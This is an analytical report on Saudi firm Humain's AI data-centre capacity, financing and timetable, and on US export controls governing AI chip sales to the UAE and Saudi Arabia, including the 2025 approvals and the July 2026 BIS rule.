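Humain launched an Nvidia-based cloud service at the start of September 2026. The service had 1.1 MW of capacity, according to Ismail (2026), and the Saudi Ministry of Commerce was one of its first customers. Based on Humain's later figures for the same type of chip (14 MW for about 6,000), 1.1 MW would be enough for roughly 470 chips. The first phase of the Nvidia plan from May 2025 was supposed to have 18,000.

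Humain said that customers were already using more than 90% of the new cloud. Middle East AI News takes this as confirmation that demand exceeds supply. That may be true at the current size, but 90% of 1.1 MW is only about 1 MW, which is very weak evidence that customers would fill a data centre a thousand times larger.

A second system uses AMD chips. AMD (2026) announced on 31 August that the system was live and serving customers. Middle East AI News reported that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, called it the company's largest cluster outside the United States for inference (running trained AI models). The announcement, which Gibson (2026) reproduces in *AMD-based AI system goes live in Saudia Arabia*, doesn't give the cluster's size. AMD (2025) had said that the joint venture would begin operating in 2026 with a first phase of 100 MW. The live cluster is presumably smaller, since the partners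 would have mentioned reaching that size.

Humain's known operating capacity is therefore 1.1 MW plus an AMD cluster of undisclosed size, though it may also have older systems. In August 2025 Amin told Bloomberg that data centres in Riyadh and Dammam would open in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 MW each, according to Reuters' *Saudi's Humain to launch data centers with US chips in early 2026* (2025). Neither of the two launches was announced with a capacity close to 100 MW.

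A much larger number, 467 MW, also appears in coverage of Humain. This is the official capacity of all data centres in Saudi Arabia, not just Humain's, in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021. It presumably includes a lot of computing unrelated to AI. Humain's new 2030 target is more than six times this national total.

### From chips to megawatts

The October 2026 expansion of Humain's deal with Nvidia makes it possible to convert Humain's chip numbers into power. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), which takes most of its details from The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), describes two phases. The first is 14 MW of Blackwell chips, starting in the fourth quarter of 2026. The second is 70 MW of the newer Vera Rubin chips in mid-2027. Of that, 50 MW is for an unnamed American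 customer and 20 MW is for Humain's own cloud. The second phase still depends on final agreements.

Some of the 84 MW announced in October may not be new. In September Humain was already planning to expand its cloud to about 35 MW by mid-2027, which is almost exactly the sum of its existing 1.1 MW, the 14 MW of Blackwell chips and the 20 MW of Vera Rubin chips. The only new capacity may therefore be the 50 MW for the American customer. Humain has not said whether the 84 MW counts towards its earlier targets.

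Dividing 84 MW by 27,000 chips gives about 3.1 kilowatts (kW) per chip. This is more than the chip itself uses, since servers also need processors, memory and networking. At the same rate, the 600,000 chips in the November 2025 plan would need:

600,000 × 3.1 kW ≈ 1.9 GW

This happens to match Humain's original target for 2030, but the plan was to deploy the chips by late 2028 and to put some of them in the United States. The chips would need 1.4 GW if they all used as much power as the Blackwell systems, and 2 GW if they all used as much as the Vera Rubin systems. The 27,000 chips in the October expansion are less than 5% of the planned 600,000.

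### What has the state financed?

The firmest funding besides Aramco's comes from the National Infrastructure Fund (Infra), a state lender. In November 2026 it signed two loan agreements with Humain worth up to $667 million, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), up to $293 million is for chips that will use about 25 MW, and up to $373 million is for substations, transmission lines and grid connections that could serve 1 GW.

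The loans follow a non-binding framework from January 2026 for up to $1.2 billion to finance 250 MW of capacity. Infra has now agreed to lend more than half of that amount, but the chip loan covers only a tenth of the capacity. The agreed amounts are maximums, and neither side has disclosed how much Humain has borrowed so far or at what interest rate.

The chip loan is $11.7 million per megawatt. Computing hardware costs $15 million to $20 million per megawatt under the assumptions used above for Stargate UAE, so Humain would need perhaps a quarter to two-fifths of the money for these chips from elsewhere, which Aramco could easily cover with its cash.

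Spending on the grid first makes sense if power connections take longer to arrive than chips, which is how Nexithon Technologies interprets the loans. A grid connection is also useful whichever company's chips Humain buys. But the kingdom risks paying for 1 GW of connections long before there are enough data centres to use them.

Aramco's cash and the two loans come to about $3.3 billion, less than the four American hyperscalers together spend in two days. At $30 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 110 MW, or less than 4% of the 3 GW target. The real gap is smaller because PIF has also put in money, partners are investing in joint ventures and some customers may bring their own chips, but Humain will still need many times what it has publicly secured.

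### PIF's tighter budget and the search for outside money

When Bloomberg reported Project Transcendence, Saudi Arabia already expected years of budget deficits and was cutting funds for Neom, the new city and industrial region on the Red Sea. PIF has since told the companies it owns to rely on it less, according to Kurt Davis Jr of the advisory firm Alvarez & Marsal. Davis told Hancock that Humain's plan to sell shares to the public was "a funding-discipline decision as much as a monetization one".

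Amin said in October 2025 that Humain aimed to list in both Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. By September 2026 he was assembling advisers for the listing, but Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) noted that it had no definite timetable or offering size.

Humain is also seeking $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors for a data-centre fund. Al-Eqtisadiah's *"هيوماين" السعودية تستهدف صندوقاً بـ2.5 مليار دولار لبناء مراكز بيانات* (2026), citing unnamed people, reports that the fund would help finance 250 MW that Humain is building with Al Moammar Information Systems, a Saudi technology company, and that the capacity could eventually reach 1 GW. This project is further along than most because Al Moammar already has a contract for the 250 MW, worth more than $2.3 billion. The contract price is again a little over $9 billion per gigawatt, so the chips are probably a separate expense.

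Mohammed Soliman of the consultancy McLarty Associates sees another motive for bringing in outside investors, who could help Humain prepare for an arrangement with Washington like G42's. Saudi Arabia lacks the favourable export status that the UAE received in July. Both explanations could be true, but the budget explanation seems sufficient on its own given the cost of the targets.

### Can Humain keep to its timetable?

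In September 2026 Humain told Bloomberg that the timetable for its long-term plans remained on track despite the war, which had damaged data centres elsewhere in the Gulf. A slow start doesn't make a 2030 target impossible, but it leaves most of the work for the last few years.

Optimistically, Humain could have roughly 335 MW plus the existing AMD cluster running by the end of 2027. That assumes completion of everything in the October Nvidia plan and the next 250 MW from the AMD joint venture, which is due to start coming online in the second half of that year. To reach 3 GW by the end of 2030, Humain would then have to add nearly 900 MW a year, almost twice the whole kingdom's capacity in early 2026.

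Oxagon, Neom's industrial city, is a less encouraging precedent. In February 2025 Neom and DataVolt agreed on a data-centre project there, with a 1.5 GW first phase due to operate by 2028. Humain has since joined, and construction began in 2026, but MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that only the first 100 MW should be available in 2028. The whole campus is now planned to be 1.5 GW.

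Davis worries that a 2029 listing would come in the middle of Humain's construction, "with most of its capex still ahead of it". Public investors would have to judge the company largely on its customer contracts, few of which have been made public. At Oxagon, the cloud provider Nebius may take up to 50 MW, half of the first 100 MW, but Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus* describes the agreement as a preliminary framework. A deal with an unnamed American customer for another 50 MW is not final. xAI's 500 MW would make a much bigger difference if it is built at the scale the companies announced.

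Humain has some freedom to slow down. It says it holds more than 200 plots for possible data centres, which it could develop as customers sign up. It can also use some of the capacity for its own AI models, although that would bring in no outside revenue to repay the loans.

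## US export conditions on AI chips for the Gulf

Data centre projects in the UAE and Saudi Arabia depend on chips from Nvidia, AMD and other American companies. These companies need an export licence from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to ship their most advanced chips to most Gulf buyers. BIS can therefore hold up a data centre even if its owner already has the land, money and electricity.

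China was not a realistic alternative supplier when the two countries made their pledges. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* put expected production of Huawei's main AI chips at about 400,000 in 2025, probably too few to meet even Chinese demand. The first planned use of Huawei's AI chips outside China, in Malaysia, involved only 3,000.

### The 2023 licence requirement and the Diffusion Rule

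The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to the Gulf since 2023 because officials feared the technology would end up in China. Under President Biden, officials also approved licences slowly, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025). The fear about China had some basis. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters report, cites a source who said organised smugglers were sending AI chips to China from several countries, including the UAE.

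G42 tried to reassure Washington by removing Huawei equipment and selling its Chinese investments. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, under an agreement with binding standards on cybersecurity and export controls. But Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* points out that control of the Chinese investments passed to another vehicle under Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42.

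In its last weeks, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided countries into three tiers. The top tier had unlimited access to American chips, the bottom tier had none, and the middle tier, which included the Gulf states, faced limits on quantity. Companies could exceed a national limit if they accepted security commitments.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, just before companies had to comply and on the eve of Trump's Gulf visit. This removed the planned cap but not the 2023 licence requirement, so the number of chips each country could buy depended on what it negotiated. The administration promised a replacement rule, but a senior BIS official told Congress in July 2026 that it no longer planned one, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

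### What the UAE agreed to in May 2025

According to the Commerce Department's official four-paragraph summary of the US–UAE agreement, *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, the United States would "facilitate" cooperation, including the Abu Dhabi campus, which would have to meet American security standards. The summary does not specify a number of chips or mention China.

Other announcements were a little more specific. The White House said the UAE would bring its national security regulations closer to America's and protect American technology from diversion. The Commerce Department said the two governments would improve identity checks on the campus's customers. None of these documents names a Chinese company or product that the UAE must avoid. Lawfare argued for terms that do, noting that TAMM, an Emirati government services platform, relied on the Chinese company Tencent's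 cloud.

The best-known figure, 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, comes from unnamed sources cited by Reuters. G42 would reportedly get a fifth of the chips, and American companies operating in the UAE would get the rest. At the later rate of about 35,000 chips per 100 MW, 500,000 chips would fill roughly 1.4 GW of data centres a year, enough to fill the 5 GW campus in about three and a half years.

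The UAE also promised matching investment in the United States, but public accounts differ on what it must match. The White House described the match in terms of the size and power of data centres in the two countries. The Star describes a dollar-for-dollar match with the value of chip shipments. Matching the full campus's capacity would cost about $150 billion at Stargate UAE's reported price, around a tenth of the $1.4 trillion pledge. Matching only the computing hardware might cost $75 billion to $100 billion.

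In The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025), G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, described the promise as matching what the company builds. The White House wording is looser, so buying into existing data centres, as MGX did with Aligned, might also count.

### Slow licensing and the November 2025 approvals

BIS issued the first licences under the agreement in autumn 2025. They covered several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American customers such as Oracle to use in the UAE, according to NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025). An American official said the licences came after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a similar amount in the United States. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had made final investments a condition of approving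 exports, which frustrated Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and several officials.

G42 was not among the first recipients. Fortune (2025) had reported in May that some Pentagon officials doubted G42 would fully separate from China. The company told Semafor (*G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, 2025) that it could safely own the chips as well as house them.

On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chip exports to G42 and Humain. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allows purchases of "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". Hawkins confirms in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* that this limit applies to each company separately. The word "equivalent" suggests that they could buy other chips with the same total computing power.

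The approvals required both companies to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS was to monitor compliance. The department did not publish the requirements, and Hawkins' sources declined to describe them. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said his company had met "very strict conditions" for its licences but gave no details.

Each approval covered enough chips for a data centre of about 100 MW, according to Just Security. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, nearly three times the number approved. Humain had planned for up to 600,000, some of them for the United States, which was 17 times the number approved. G42's allowance was about a third of the 100,000 chips originally planned for the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE. Oracle, which is to help operate the site, could perhaps supply some of the remaining chips under its own licences.

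Little is known about chip deliveries to G42 or Humain before July 2026. The UAE Embassy says G42's first batch had arrived by May, but its size is unknown. Just Security reports that Humain received some Blackwell chips in December 2025, but the total is not public.

### What changed in July 2026

BIS sorts countries into groups that determine which goods companies can export to them without individual licences. On 10 July 2026 it removed the UAE from groups D:3 and D:4, which restrict exports related to chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and added it to A:5, a favoured group that includes South Korea, India and many European countries. The change makes it easier to export some military equipment, satellites and industrial technology to approved buyers.

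The rule in the Federal Register keeps the licence requirement for AI chips exported to the UAE and exempts only certain buyers. Joining Country Group A:5 would normally have ended this requirement as well, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it only to less favoured country groups and to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in certain countries, including China.

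| Buyer in the UAE | Licence needed for advanced AI chips? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | Excludes state-owned companies and contractors |
| G42 and Core42, its cloud company | No | Approval expires on 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No | No expiry date |
| MGX | Yes | BIS intends to review applications favourably |
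| Other companies | Yes | They can ask BIS to add them to the approved list |

The licence exemption for AI chips therefore covers only the UAE government and approved companies, as Freifeld (2026) correctly reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips*. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* corrects reports that it covers the whole country. An Emirati bank that wants its own Nvidia servers, for example, still needs a licence unless BIS adds it to the list. A shipment is exempt only if BIS has approved both the final recipient and every end user. Other US restrictions on dangerous uses and banned users still apply.

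The change is still large for the Abu Dhabi campus, because G42, OpenAI and Oracle are all on the list. BIS expects the whole rule to reduce licence applications by only about 50 a year, but a single application can cover tens of thousands of chips.

MGX's position is weaker than G42's. Morgan Lewis notes that BIS promises favourable review only in its explanation of the rule, not in the regulations, so MGX-related shipments still need individual approval.

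### Must G42 become an American company?

G42 and Core42 lose their approval automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. If they have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to stay on the list. Morgan Lewis points out that the rule does not define this phrase. It could mean moving G42's legal headquarters to the United States or selling most of its shares to Americans. Emirati officials have reportedly promised majority American ownership, according to Just Security.

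In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States, according to TNW's summary of the report, *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. The executives had made no final decision, and G42 declined to comment. No sale appears to have been announced by early December, four months before the deadline.

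TNW seems to overstate the problem when it argues that no operator can finance a multi-gigawatt project if it has to keep requalifying for access to chips. The eight American companies have no deadline, and under the plan reported in 2025 they were to receive four-fifths of the chips. The deadline would matter more if G42 owns most of the chips at Stargate UAE, which Epoch AI thinks is likely. G42 could then try to import as many as possible before April, or ask its American partners to buy them instead.

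Missing the deadline might not cut G42 off for long. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide on a request for approval, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. BIS could also extend the current approval. But a lender would have to consider that a future administration might refuse.

### Saudi Arabia's position

Saudi Arabia had no comparable status in September 2026, and there was no sign of change by early December, so Humain still needs licences. The Japan Times (2025) reported that under a planned US–Saudi agreement, Washington would look favourably on applications for a negotiated number of chips, which is weaker than an exemption.

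The November 2025 approval, which covers the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips, may already be too small for Humain's plans. Humain's October 2026 deal with Nvidia involves about 6,000 Blackwell chips and 21,000 Vera Rubin chips. If each Vera Rubin chip counts as more than about 1.4 GB300s, the deal would exceed the limit even without Humain's AMD chips. Humain might need another approval for the second phase, unless its unnamed American customer has its own licence.

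Links to Chinese AI could complicate a Saudi request for better treatment. Humain has promised not to buy Huawei equipment, but the venture capital arm of its co-owner Aramco joined a $400 million funding round for the Chinese AI developer Zhipu in 2024, according to Lawfare. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to become a template for other partners in the region. If it does, Humain would probably need BIS to approve it by name, as G42 did.

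### The case for the exports and the case against

The administration presents the July rule partly as a reward for military cooperation. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), BIS cites the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. BIS also says the UAE has reaffirmed its promise of matching investment. Lutnick made a broader commercial argument in 2025, saying that American companies would run the data centres and sell American cloud services throughout the region.

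David Sacks, the White House AI adviser at the time of the May 2025 deal, dismissed fears that China would get the chips. He wrote that AI hardware is "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase" and that inspectors could check that it was still there (reported in The National, 2025). Counting servers should make large-scale smuggling harder to hide, but it would not show who is using them. A Chinese company could still rent computing power in Abu Dhabi over the internet.

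A Just Security article describes this as a major weakness of the July rule. Washington had limited Chinese remote access through conditions in export licences, and those limits disappear when a buyer no longer needs a licence. The article also raises the concern that the United States will have less information and legal authority to prevent the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

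The UAE has responded with a monitoring system that G42 is testing. It is supposed to show American officials in real time who is using G42's chips. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, praised the system as unprecedented transparency but also called it voluntary, so it is not clear what would happen if G42 stopped sharing the data. The April 2027 deadline gives G42 a good reason to cooperate until then. After that, Washington's influence will depend on the terms of any new approval or American ownership.

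Critics also question what the United States gained. An analysis in Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on China or Russia. BIS cites an investment promise, but the UAE had already made it in 2025. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, warned that year that the Abu Dhabi deal could undermine AI construction in America. Matching investment would answer that objection if it paid for new data centres, but less so if it mainly bought existing ones.

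The Trump family's business ties to Emirati investors have made the policy more controversial. Shortly before Trump returned to office, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the family's cryptocurrency venture, for about $500 million. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX later used World Liberty's dollar-linked cryptocurrency to invest $2 billion in Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Lutnick to testify about the July rule and its security risks.

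At a congressional hearing in February 2026, Helberg denied a link, arguing that the UAE could have obtained everything it received anyway because the United States wants to export AI chips. That is a reasonable defence of the November approvals, which Saudi Arabia received on the same terms. It explains the July rule less well, since that rule came later and favoured only the UAE, although the UAE's role in the war is another possible explanation. According to TNW, no investigation has found improper conduct, and the order of events does not prove that the payments influenced policy.

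The exemption could be short-lived. BIS issued the rule without a public comment period, and a later administration could presumably withdraw it just as quickly. Just Security expected more scrutiny if control of Congress changed in the November 2026 elections. Democrats won both houses and take control in January 2027, three months before G42's deadline.
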